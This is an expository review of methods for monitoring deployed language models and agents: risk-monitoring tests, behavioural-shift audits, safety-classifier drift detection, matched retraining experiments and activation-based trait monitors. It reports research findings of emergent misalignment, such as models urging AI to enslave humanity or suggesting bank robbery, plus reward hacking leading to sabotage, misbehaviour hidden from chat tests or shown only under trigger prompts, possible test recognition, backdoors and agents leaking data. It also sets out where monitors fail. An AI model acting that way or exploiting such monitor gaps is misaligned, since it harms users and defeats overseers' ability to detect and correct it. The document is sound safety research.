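Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small number of true labels with many labels from another model. The estimated risk is

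average loss by the model's labels on the large sample + (average loss by true labels − average loss by the model's labels, both on the small sample)

Suppose a judge model calls 5% of a large sample of replies harmful. On a small sample, it calls 4% harmful while doctors call 7% harmful. The judge's figure is 3 points too low on the small sample, so the corrected estimate for the large sample is 5 + 3 = 8%. On average, this correction gives the right answer however bad the judge is. A good judge makes the estimate more precise, and the method can give a poor judge less weight, using only earlier data to set that weight. The corrected estimates then go into the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas.

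The method doesn't assume anything about the judge's accuracy, but the small sample must represent the same replies as the large one, from the same period. If doctors see mostly English conversations and the judge fails mostly in Spanish, the correction will be wrong. The doctors' labels must also be correct, because the formula can't remove mistakes that the doctors share with the judge.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered questions from several benchmarks. They introduced harder questions from step 200, and the running risk passed its limit at step 280. With one true label and 15 model labels at each step, the combined method raised the alarm at around step 500, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised it at around 530. The alarms came at about steps 760 and 800 in an experiment with increasingly noisy images, and a third monitor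 that used no true labels never raised one.

The reduction in delay is therefore modest, from about 250 steps after the limit to about 220 in the language-model experiment. A better judge helped more, moving the average alarm from step 509 with a small open model to step 450 with GPT-4.1. These experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and using the usual 5% would delay every alarm. In the language-model experiment, the observed false alarm rate stayed below its target, as the theory predicts.

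### Auditing a language model's behaviour

All of these methods need a loss, and a company may not have one for everything a chatbot can do. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares the current version of a model with an earlier one, using any program that scores each reply between 0 and 1. The test is intended for a developer who keeps training a model for other purposes, or a regulator who certified a model and can reach it only through an API.

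**The statistic.** The auditor sends each new prompt to both versions and scores the two replies. A small neural network, φ, converts each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. It learns from earlier prompts to give high numbers to scores that are typical of the old version and low numbers to scores that are typical of the new one. The auditor then multiplies her stake by

[1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)] / e^ε

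where ε is the tolerance. If the network has learned a real difference, the first number is usually larger than the second and the stake tends to grow. If it has learned only noise, its bets don't pay on average. The auditor declares a change when the stake reaches 20. With growth of 1% per prompt, that takes about 300 prompts.

The method defines the distance between two versions as the largest average of φ(old score) − φ(new score) that any permitted network φ can achieve. If this distance is no more than ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so the bet is fair or unfavourable and Ville's inequality applies again.

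The test compares entire distributions of scores, not only their averages. Richter and colleagues give an example of two distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, where about 16% of one lies below a safety limit and none of the other does. But the distance between distributions doesn't show the direction of change, so the test raises the same alarm whether the new version becomes less toxic or more toxic.

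**Detecting any change.** The first experiments used a tolerance of zero and three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. The researchers trained each model on 50,000 unsafe answers to remove its safety training, and saved ten versions during the process. They collected replies to a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and scored them with Perspective, an online tool that estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic.

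Even for the Llama versions closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts. More distant versions took fewer prompts to detect, often a few hundred. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

They also repeated an ordinary two-sample test on the same growing data. For two of the three models, it raised false alarms in two of 24 runs (8.3%). They take this as evidence that repeated looking inflates errors, but a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would raise at least two false alarms in 24 runs about a third of the time. The general argument about repeated looking is much stronger than this experiment.

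**Allowing some change.** To set a tolerance, the researchers changed only Llama's sampling settings, such as temperature, and measured how far the scores moved, which was a distance of 0.0038. They then trained five copies of Llama on ordinary tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation, mathematics and writing code. At this tolerance, the test detected all five copies in every run of 4,000 prompts. Detections became rarer as the researchers raised the tolerance towards each copy's true distance.

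Mean toxicity rose after this harmless-looking training. The most toxic model in the comparison was a copy trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It scored higher than a version that someone else had deliberately trained to refuse less.

The tolerance of 0.0038 reflects ordinary variation, not how much change users can accept. It is also hard to interpret because it depends on the network and on how much data the network has been given. For two of the versions without safety training, the estimated distance was still rising after the researchers had used every prompt in the set. An auditor who sets ε from a small sample may get a much stricter limit than she intended.

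The second application, translation, used a different scorer, BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference translation. The tolerance was the distance between Llama with a plain prompt and Llama with a few worked examples in its prompt. The test then compared plain Llama with Aya, a model built for many languages. Average BLEU was 0.17 for Llama and 0.30 for Aya, an improvement that the test detected in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

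With larger versions of both models, adding worked examples raised Llama's score from 0.08 to 0.12, and Aya also scored 0.12. The tolerance was therefore about eight times as large as before, and the test found no difference larger than that in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. So the same rule for choosing a tolerance can produce very different standards.

### The scorer limits what the test can find

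The choice of scorer limits this test just as the choice of kernel limits a test based on MMD. If two versions of a model have the same distribution of scores, no number of prompts will reliably reveal a change.

Suppose the health chatbot begins to give parents the adult dose of a drug for small children. Its replies are as polite as before, so its toxicity score stays at 0.02. A test that uses Perspective would miss the change whether it sampled 2,000 replies or 2 million, while a doctor reading them would notice it quickly. The toxicity score may also rise when the advice has improved, for example if the chatbot starts to quote abusive messages back to teenagers who ask how to report bullying.

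| Change in the chatbot | Toxicity score | Doctor's score for dosing | BLEU against the March replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite but dangerous doses | Same | Worse | Almost the same |
| Insults alongside correct doses | Worse | Same | Somewhat lower |
| Correct advice in new words | Same | Same | Much lower |

BLEU would give the strongest signal for the harmless change in the last row. Even in translation, the task it was designed for, its score can reflect the form of the output rather than its quality. Richter and colleagues noticed that Llama sometimes added unnecessary English text or misinterpreted its instructions, which may have lowered its scores regardless of how good the translation was.

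Random errors in the scorer do less damage. When the researchers added noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually detected changes about as often. A scorer that is consistently too strict causes no difficulty, as long as the network can still tell the same replies apart. Richter and colleagues argue that even a rough substitute for the true score can be useful if the two are correlated, though they warn that a change in something unrelated may then trigger an alarm. The correlation may also disappear after an update. For example, polite replies might no longer tend to contain good advice.

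They acknowledge that nobody has a good scorer for some of the most serious behaviours, including deception and deliberate underperformance on tests. Their method also isn't designed to detect very isolated changes, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger), because ordinary prompts would almost never contain the trigger.

An auditor can test several scores together, with one tolerance for their joint distribution. The method doesn't yet support a separate tolerance for each, so she would have to run several tests and divide the 5% among them. (Whether a loss or a score corresponds to real harm is a question for independent outcomes.)

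### Monitoring the safety filters

A chatbot's filter often relies on a safety classifier, a model that scores each message for danger. The classifier can become unreliable when people start writing differently. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether the classifier's scores could reveal such a shift without labels.

The study covered four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, and five kinds of shift: paraphrased harmful prompts, a mixture of languages, harmful text inside long harmless passages, known attempts to trick chatbots, and prompts with automatically optimised endings. Each simulated stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of the shifted sets. A monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between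 their cumulative distributions.

A sliding window lacks the kind of guarantee that Ville's inequality provides, so Leong set the alarm threshold by simulation, using 50 streams with no shift. In 86.8% of 800 combinations of classifier, shift, window and random seed, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none in a matching stream without a shift. With the shorter window, the alarm took about 40 prompts on average.

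The test made fast detection easy because the prompts changed abruptly from harmless to mostly harmful. Even a classifier that recognised every harmful prompt would set off the alarm, because its scores would jump. Leong states that the benchmark measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. An operator who gets this alarm can't tell whether the filter has failed or is correctly responding to an attack.

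Leong documents defects in several of the test sets. The software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 long passages contained no harmful text. In samples Leong reviewed by hand, 14–20% of the paraphrases and 20–30% of the mixed-language prompts were refusals from the model that was supposed to write them. In a small check, removing the refusals identified among the paraphrases made little difference.

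The false-alarm rates, from 2.0% to 9.5% depending on the classifier, are also less reliable than they appear because the prompts in the no-shift streams overlapped with those used to set the threshold. When DeBERTa, one of the classifiers, received more varied ordinary traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the monitor. An alternative monitor based on betting kept false alarms to 1% or less, but its no-shift streams came from the same 500 scores as its reference. It detected every shift for the two smaller classifiers but only 57–77% of shifts for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

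The current version of the study makes nineteen corrections to the previous public version. Two of them fixed errors in the detector's code. Leong then reran all 800 combinations, and the success rate rose only from 86.6% to 86.8%. Leong also withdrew a comparison between the betting test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on streams with few shifted prompts. The claim that each classifier has its own pattern of strengths and weaknesses is also weaker than it first seems, because the combination of classifier and shift type explained 18.6% of the variation in delay among successful runs but only 2–3% in an analysis that accounted for runs without a valid detection.

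The 800 combinations were cut down from a preregistered plan for 3,600. Some follow-up experiments were cut even further. One mixed a small share of shifted prompts into normal traffic, which resembles a rare harm much more closely than a complete switch. The plan called for 500 streams without a shift and 100 with one at each level of mixing, but Leong ran 50 and 20. These runs covered only one classifier, used simulated scores, and started every detector at the moment of the shift. Leong describes the results as exploratory.

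## Do signals of change separate harmful retraining from harmless retraining?

Suppose the health company's vendor retrains its model on 6,000 medical conversations. The chatbot's wording will change, and a two-sample test with enough replies will detect the update whether the conversations contained good or dangerous advice. Detection alone therefore doesn't help the company decide whether to worry. To find out whether a signal responds to harm, a researcher has to compare how it behaves after harmful and harmless training.

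### Matched copies

The researcher starts with one model and trains two copies of it. Both learn from the same questions, with the same number of examples and the same settings, but one copy gets correct answers and the other gets harmful ones. She also keeps the original. The total change in the harmful copy then splits into two parts:

harmful copy − original = (correct copy − original) + (harmful copy − correct copy)

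The first bracket is the effect of training itself. The second is the effect of the harmful content, plus any chance difference between the two training runs.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University measured three versions of a small model. The original refused 87.1% of harmful requests, the copy trained on correct medical advice refused 78.6%, and the copy trained on harmful advice refused 62.3%. Of the total fall of 24.8 percentage points, 8.5 came from training itself and 16.3 from the harmful content, though both figures are rough because the test used only 35 requests. Without the copy trained on correct advice, someone could easily have blamed the harmful advice for the whole fall.

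The researcher can also vary the dose, the share of harmful answers in a training set of fixed size. A signal that rises steadily with the dose is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Comparing doses also shows how much harmful data it takes to make the signal detectable.

### Emergent misalignment

One might expect a model trained on bad medical advice to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave as before. Betley and co-authors showed in 2025 that the damage can spread much further. They trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. (A misaligned model is, roughly, one that acts against the interests of the people it is supposed to serve.)

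Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used matched training sets to check that wrong answers were responsible for the misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. In every subject, the copies trained on wrong answers became misaligned and those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot in a training set, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

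The effect also occurs in large models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a 70-billion-parameter model's share of misaligned replies from zero to 40.7%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions, so a short test can easily miss it.

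Misalignment can also follow from training that nobody designed to be harmful. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a model became more misaligned only in training runs where it learned to cheat on the tasks that earned it rewards. This is weaker evidence than a matched experiment would give, because the researchers didn't control which runs led to cheating, and those runs may have differed in other ways.

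### An instrument with known doses

Kaplan trained copies of two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Only Qwen has a phase for writing out its reasoning before it answers. Each medical training set had 6,000 questions, and the share with subtly harmful answers instead of correct ones ranged from none to all. Sets with more harmful answers included all the harmful answers from the sets with fewer.

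The tests covered three dispositions, Kaplan's word for a model's stable tendencies:

- **Self-interest.** 30 questions ask whether the model would decline resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require.
- **Oversight.** 30 questions ask whether it would accept being stopped or modified by its operator.
- **Harmful requests.** 35 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, ask for help that the model should refuse.

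Each question in the first two sets came in six paraphrases, and a judge model labelled each reply as aligned or not. "Disposition drift" is Kaplan's term for the difference in the share of aligned replies between a copy and its reference. In most comparisons, the reference is the copy trained only on correct advice. Disposition drift is therefore a behavioural change between two versions, neither of which has to be in use.

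For the null test, every copy answered every question twice. On self-interest, two samples from the same copy typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 copies, the number expected by chance. When the judge rescored 600 replies, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' replies, so adding questions would improve precision more than a more consistent judge.

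On the self-interest questions, the minimum detectable change was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, because that model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and its replies varied little. For Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, it was between 6.5 and 11 points. To detect a 5-point change in those cases, Kaplan would need between 50 and 140 questions instead of 30. On the 35 harmful requests, the minimum detectable change was between 11 and 23 points.

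Kaplan had chosen self-interest and oversight after a trial run on seven dispositions. In that run, harmful training lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, well within the noise, but lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points. Effects chosen because they are large tend to shrink when measured again, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study. There, the self-interest score fell by about 12 points, still four times the minimum detectable change.

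### The same weights, with reasoning on and off

The central result comes from asking the same trained copies of Qwen the same questions in both modes. The table shows how far each copy's share of aligned self-interest replies fell below the correct-advice copy's. It also shows how often each copy gave harmful answers to 240 medical questions not in its training data.

| Harmful share of training data | Drop, Qwen with reasoning | Drop, Qwen without | Drop, Llama | Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | Harmful medical answers, Qwen without |
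|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 | – | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | – | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 | 7% | 54% |

At 75% harmful data, the drop with reasoning on is 1.2 points, with an interval from a drop of 3.2 to a rise of 1.4, so the test detected no change. With reasoning off, the same weights give a drop of 30.4 points. An operator who tested only with reasoning on, the default mode, would conclude that the harmful data had almost no effect on the model.

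Kaplan also calculated how large a change could remain undetected. At 75% harmful with reasoning on, the equivalence bound is 2.9 points, or 4.3 for a second copy trained with a different random seed. Both are within Kaplan's 5-point reference, although neither the bounds nor the reference was fixed before the measurements. The bounds also leave out differences between servers, which moved the unmodified model's readings by up to about 3 points. At 25% harmful with reasoning off, the bound is 9.2 points, so that result doesn't establish whether there was a change.

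The size of the drop is uncertain. The headline figure is 30.4 points, but two later experiments that repeated the comparison with no reasoning found drops of 20.9 and 22.9 points. All three drops are far too large to be noise.

A small amount of reasoning removed most of the drop at 75% harmful. When Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 256 word fragments, usually before the model had finished, the drop shrank from 20.9 points to 4.7. At 100% harmful, it shrank only by about half, from 39.8 points to 20.4. Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with 256 fragments of filler, such as repeated dots. The drop at 75% harmful was then about 15 points, compared with 23 when nothing came before the answer, but the benefit of filler was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

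Kaplan checked whether the model was reasoning its way to a selfish conclusion and then giving a respectable answer. When 75% of the training examples were harmful, this happened in only 6 of 349 replies. The gap between answering directly and answering after reasoning is more likely to exist because the training examples contained no reasoning, so the training mainly changed the direct answers. Reasoning may also restore some of the influence of the original safety training. Adding reasoning to the training examples would test whether its absence caused the gap, which should then close.

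Operators can't assume that reasoning makes a model safer in every respect. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and a larger Qwen model judge sources, with and without reasoning. In both modes, impossible statistics influenced all four models about as much as valid ones. This weakness didn't come from retraining on harmful data, so the study doesn't contradict Kaplan.

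The health company should include the reasoning setting in its description of what it tested. Suppose it approved the copy trained on 75% harmful advice after seeing harmful answers to 2% of medical questions, and the vendor then switched reasoning off to save money. The rate of harmful answers would rise to 42% without any change to the weights. The true figures are probably higher, because the judge recognised only 77% of the answers known to be harmful.

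The evidence is limited. It comes from a single-author preprint, most doses had only one training run, and both models have fewer than ten billion parameters. Kaplan used training data designed to be harmful, whereas a vendor's update would usually contain much less harmful material and many other modifications. It is unknown whether reasoning has the same effect in the far larger models that most companies rent.

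A second topic gave mixed results. Training on risky rather than prudent financial advice lowered Llama's aligned rate on self-interest by 41 points but Qwen's by only 6 with reasoning on. Qwen's drop was no longer statistically clear once Kaplan excluded replies that took no position.

### Reading traits from a model's activations

A vendor can also examine a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. Researchers have found that many traits correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers, so moving the activations along that direction makes the trait stronger or weaker.

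To find such a direction, a researcher gives the model instructions that call for the trait and records the average activations, h₊. She then does the same with instructions that call for the opposite, which gives h₋. The direction is the difference, scaled to length 1:

d = (h₊ − h₋) / ‖h₊ − h₋‖

To read the trait, she multiplies each number in the model's average activations by the matching number in d and adds the results. Suppose each set of activations had only two numbers, with h₊ = (4, 3) and h₋ = (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). If the average activations are (2, 1) before retraining and (3, 2) afterwards, the reading rises from 2.0 to 3.4.

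Runjin Chen and co-authors (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions of this kind for character traits such as "evil". According to *Concept Influence* (2026), these vectors can also help identify training data that would give a model an unwanted persona.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured seven traits together: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They used 30 questions and five instructions for each side of a trait, giving 150 sets of activations per side. During later training, they saved a checkpoint (a version of the model) every ten steps, ran 115 neutral questions through it, and recorded how far all seven readings had moved.

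The researchers then trained a program to predict the rate of misaligned replies from these seven movements. It learned from four kinds of training data, one of them a harmless control, school mathematics. They tested it on three further kinds, using four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if a judge model rated more than 6% of its replies misaligned. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

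| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All seven trait readings | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss, the model's error on its training data | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits mattered. Monitoring seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and monitoring seven random directions missed 43.9%. The monitor was less useful as an early warning. In four of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the replies crossed the 6% line. In 16 it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint, and in the other four it did so later.

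The low rate of false alarms is only limited evidence that the signals separate harmful retraining from harmless retraining. Of the 251 safe checkpoints, 156 came from training on number sequences, which barely changed the models' activations. The other 95 came from early stages of runs that later became dangerous. A harder test would include harmless training that changes the model a lot.

Nghiem and colleagues tested this with matched data about extreme sports. For each prompt, one copy of the model learned a dangerous reply and another learned a harmless one. On Llama, harmless training moved the internal readings 72% as far as dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. This is the best evidence that a pattern of internal readings can separate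 harmful retraining from harmless retraining.

Kaplan took the same seven readings from the medical copies, and the results show why a single reading isn't enough. Training on correct advice moved Qwen's power-seeking reading, and the harmful content then moved it further by about half as much. But the correct-advice copy gave no more self-interested replies than the original. A vendor who treated any large movement as dangerous would have rejected this harmless copy.

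The reading was much more informative when measured from the correct-advice copy. At 75% harmful, it had moved 71% as far as at 100%, the same proportion as Qwen's behaviour with reasoning off. Readings also varied between training runs: two copies trained on identical data with different seeds differed by up to about a fifth of the full movement on some traits. Error bars based only on the choice of test questions are therefore much too narrow.

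The two studies are compatible because Kaplan examined individual readings, while Nghiem and colleagues trained a program to interpret all seven together, using examples of both harmful and harmless training. But the program depends on those examples, and it missed 68% of the dangerous checkpoints when all the harmful-advice data and the extreme sports data were left out. It missed about 22% when retraining changed all of a model's weights instead of a small added set. It missed every dangerous checkpoint on a larger Qwen model it had not been trained on, though retraining the program on that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. A vendor would have to recalibrate the program after most major changes, which requires new harmful copies and new labels.

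### Harmless for which harm?

Kaplan's correct-advice copies are harmless only by some measures. The table compares them with the original models.

| Model | Aligned replies on self-interest | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning | +1.1 points | −9 points |
| Qwen without reasoning | +5.0 | −31 |
| Llama | −2.2 | −19 |

The self-interest results show no sign of serious harm, although the interval for Llama is wide enough to include a fall of more than 5 points. Llama and Qwen without reasoning refused considerably fewer harmful requests after training only on good medical advice. These comparisons were not in the original plan. The 19-point fall in refusals is also about the smallest change that 35 requests could reliably detect, so its exact size means little.

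*RefusalGuard* (2026) makes the effect more credible. Two open models in that study became substantially less safe after training on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, although the loss was smaller than after harmful training. Nghiem and colleagues used the same collection as their harmless control, which is consistent with this result because they were trying to detect emergent misalignment and left refusals out of their score. An update that passes their monitor could therefore still have made the model easier to misuse.

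The choice of reference therefore depends on the question. The vendor should compare the new model with a copy trained on matched harmless data to find out whether harmful content caused a change, and with the model customers were using to decide whether they are at greater risk than before. On refusals, the harmful copy of Qwen with reasoning was 16 points worse than the correct-advice copy and 25 points worse than the original, which is the drop customers would experience.

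Some signals change after retraining whether or not the retraining was harmful. The original Qwen almost always finished its reasoning within the 8,000-token limit. After training on correct advice, it ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the test questions, compared with 40% after training on fully harmful advice. An operator could detect that the model had changed by counting these failures, without a judge, but the difference between the two rates was too small to tell harmful retraining from harmless retraining.

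### When misalignment depends on the context

A test can also miss harmful retraining because its questions don't resemble the situations in which the model misbehaves. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and co-authors (2025) in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned in other ways, including sabotage. After further safety training with chat-style prompts, the model's answers to chat tests looked aligned, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

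Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced the same kind of gap on purpose. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its replies were misaligned. They then added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which made the prompt resemble the training data. With that instruction, 25.0% of replies were misaligned after training on 90% insecure code, and 22.3% after training on 20%.

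An unusual prompt could cause strange answers by itself, so this kind of test also needs a harmless control. In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model seemed aligned on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its replies were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. With the same wording, copies trained on secure code had a misalignment rate near zero, so the prompt alone was not the cause.

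These hidden effects make an internal alarm harder to interpret when the model's replies still look normal. Wang and colleagues found that a feature in GPT-4o's activations, which they named "toxic persona", rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad. Their tests detected misaligned replies only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) claims to detect harmful training data at a share of 1%, with no false alarms after harmless training, although the replies show no sign of it until the share exceeds 7.5%.

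Such an alarm may be correct even when the ordinary tests are clean, because the ordinary questions may not bring out the danger. Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned replies from models trained on only 5% insecure code when they asked for Python formatting. Still, not every internal change is harmful. Kaplan's power-seeking reading hardly moved after training on data that was 7.5% harmful, but moved a great deal after training on correct advice.

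Test questions can also mislead if a model recognises them and behaves better than it would with a customer. Two judge models rated how much Kaplan's questions resembled a test, giving an average of 6 out of 7. Among the self-interest questions, changes were no smaller on the more test-like ones, which is somewhat reassuring. But Kaplan had no real users' questions for comparison and didn't study a model that deliberately conceals its behaviour. All these experiments also measured harm by a judge model's label on a reply, and nobody acted on the medical advice.

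## How is a monitor validated against outcomes defined without it?

When a judge model labels which replies are harmful, as in the retraining experiments, a monitor can succeed just by matching those labels. But an untreated heart attack is a harm regardless of how the judge labeled the advice. To learn whether alarms correspond to such harms, an operator has to record the harms separately and compare them with the alarms.

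### Criterion validity and circular validation

Criterion validity is how well a score agrees with, or predicts, a separately measured outcome that matters in its own right. A driving theory test has criterion validity if people who do well on it later have fewer accidents. For the health company's urgency score, the outcome might be a hospital record showing that a user with a heart attack arrived too late for the usual treatment.

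Validation is circular when the same judge, rule or simulation both defines the harm and scores the monitor. Suppose the company tests its judge model, which flags harmful replies, on replies that the same model labelled earlier. Agreement of 98% would show only that the judge is consistent. If it wrongly classifies ibuprofen as safe for people with kidney disease, it will approve the same dangerous replies both times. A second judge model trained on similar text may well make the same mistake.

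Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, make a logical argument for using outside information. If two runs of a system leave identical records and only one has departed from its goal, a monitor that reads only the records must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. Their example is an invented reference in a bibliography, which can look exactly like a real one until somebody searches for the article. Adding monitors that read the same records doesn't help. The argument doesn't show how often such pairs occur. A monitor without outside information might be right nearly all the time, but its operator would need outside information to find that out.

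### A simulation that builds in the warning

De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated a population of AI agents at a bank. The authors work at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander. Each decision fell into one of eight categories, one of them prohibited, and two monitors saw 400 decisions at each of 300 steps. One monitor counted prohibited decisions. The other compared all eight categories with their expected shares:

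M₂ = 1 − (Jensen–Shannon divergence between observed and expected shares) / log 2

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and log 2 when they don't overlap, so M₂ falls from 1 towards 0 as behaviour moves away from what the bank expects.

In half of the 200 runs, nothing changed. In the other half, the researchers reshuffled the harmless categories for 70 steps before raising the prohibited share towards 35%. They counted a violation once that share passed 10%. With both monitors limited to a false-alarm rate of 5%, M₂ gave a median of 65 steps' warning and the simple count gave 12.

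Most of the 65 steps come from the 70 steps of reshuffling built into the simulation. A longer reshuffle would probably have produced a longer warning, and with no reshuffle M₂ would have lost most of its advantage. In the simulation, harm always followed the reshuffling. A real bank's decisions also shift for harmless reasons, such as when it launches a new kind of loan. M₂ could raise an alarm then too, but the 5% false-alarm rate doesn't cover such cases because the clean runs contained no reshuffling.

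The researchers call the sequence deliberately constructed and say the result shows only that M₂ can warn earlier when the distribution changes before a violation occurs, not that it is better in general. They add that M₂ can react to harmless change and miss harm that leaves the shares unchanged, and that the size of the effect won't carry over to real banks. They propose comparing M₂ with recorded violations in live systems and with simpler methods such as CUSUM. They also want outside partners who can publish the results whatever they are, since a bank that evaluates its own controls has an incentive to find that they work.

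Their other simulation does use an outcome that is separate from the checks on each component. Each of the 200 credit-scoring components passed its fairness check because it treated applicants with the same estimated risk alike. But the estimates were noisier for people with short credit histories, and the components became increasingly averse to uncertainty. The gap in approval rates between the two groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points while every component kept passing its check. The researchers then added a control that kept the gap at 5.2 points. It measured the gap directly and intervened whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, so the researchers acknowledge that its success doesn't show it would work with late or inaccurate data.

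### How often is an alarm right?

Three measures describe how well a monitor's flags match an outcome. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a monitor for AI agents that work with files, commands and email. An agent might read a confidential file and later send an email, and each step could look harmless even though together they leak data. The monitor is designed to predict such violations a few steps ahead. In a test on 72 traces (records of everything an agent did during a task), it detected 94.7% of violations and flagged 11.8% of the safe traces.

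| | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 36 | 4 |
| No alarm | 2 | 30 |

Sensitivity is 36/38, specificity is 30/34, and the positive predictive value is 36/40, or 90%. But more than half of the test traces contained a violation, because the researchers had designed the tasks to offer opportunities for one. In ordinary use, violations should be much rarer. The positive predictive value depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful:

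positive predictive value = sensitivity × base rate / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The next table applies the monitor's published rates to 10,000 traces.

| Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53%, as in the test | 5,000 | 556 | 90% |
| 10% | 947 | 1,062 | 47% |
| 1% | 95 | 1,168 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,179 | 0.8% |

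If 1% of traces were harmful, about 12 of every 13 alarms would be false, even though the monitor's sensitivity and specificity would be unchanged. This estimate is rough because it rests on four false alarms. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 5% to 27%, so between about 3% and 16% of alarms would be correct.

If 1% of traces are harmful, the monitor can flag at most about 1% of harmless traces for half of its alarms to be right. A test with 34 harmless traces could not have shown this, because even with no false alarms, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 9% on the false alarm rate. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 harmless traces without a false alarm.

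Some harms are much rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, only about 1% of the alarms from a monitor with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be correct. The monitor could still be worthwhile if a trained person read the conversation behind each alarm, since about 100 readings would find one person who may need help, but it would be a very poor basis for locking accounts automatically.

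### What counted as a violation?

The 94.7% also depends on how Dhodapkar and Pishori defined a violation. They described an agent's situation by the most sensitive data it had seen, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. They used twelve rules to convert these facts into a risk level. They counted a violation when an agent had seen sensitive data or passwords, used the network, and done something irreversible. In 85% of steps, fixed rules determined the situation from the names of the tools and the sensitivity of the files. Claude Haiku, a small language model, classified the rest.

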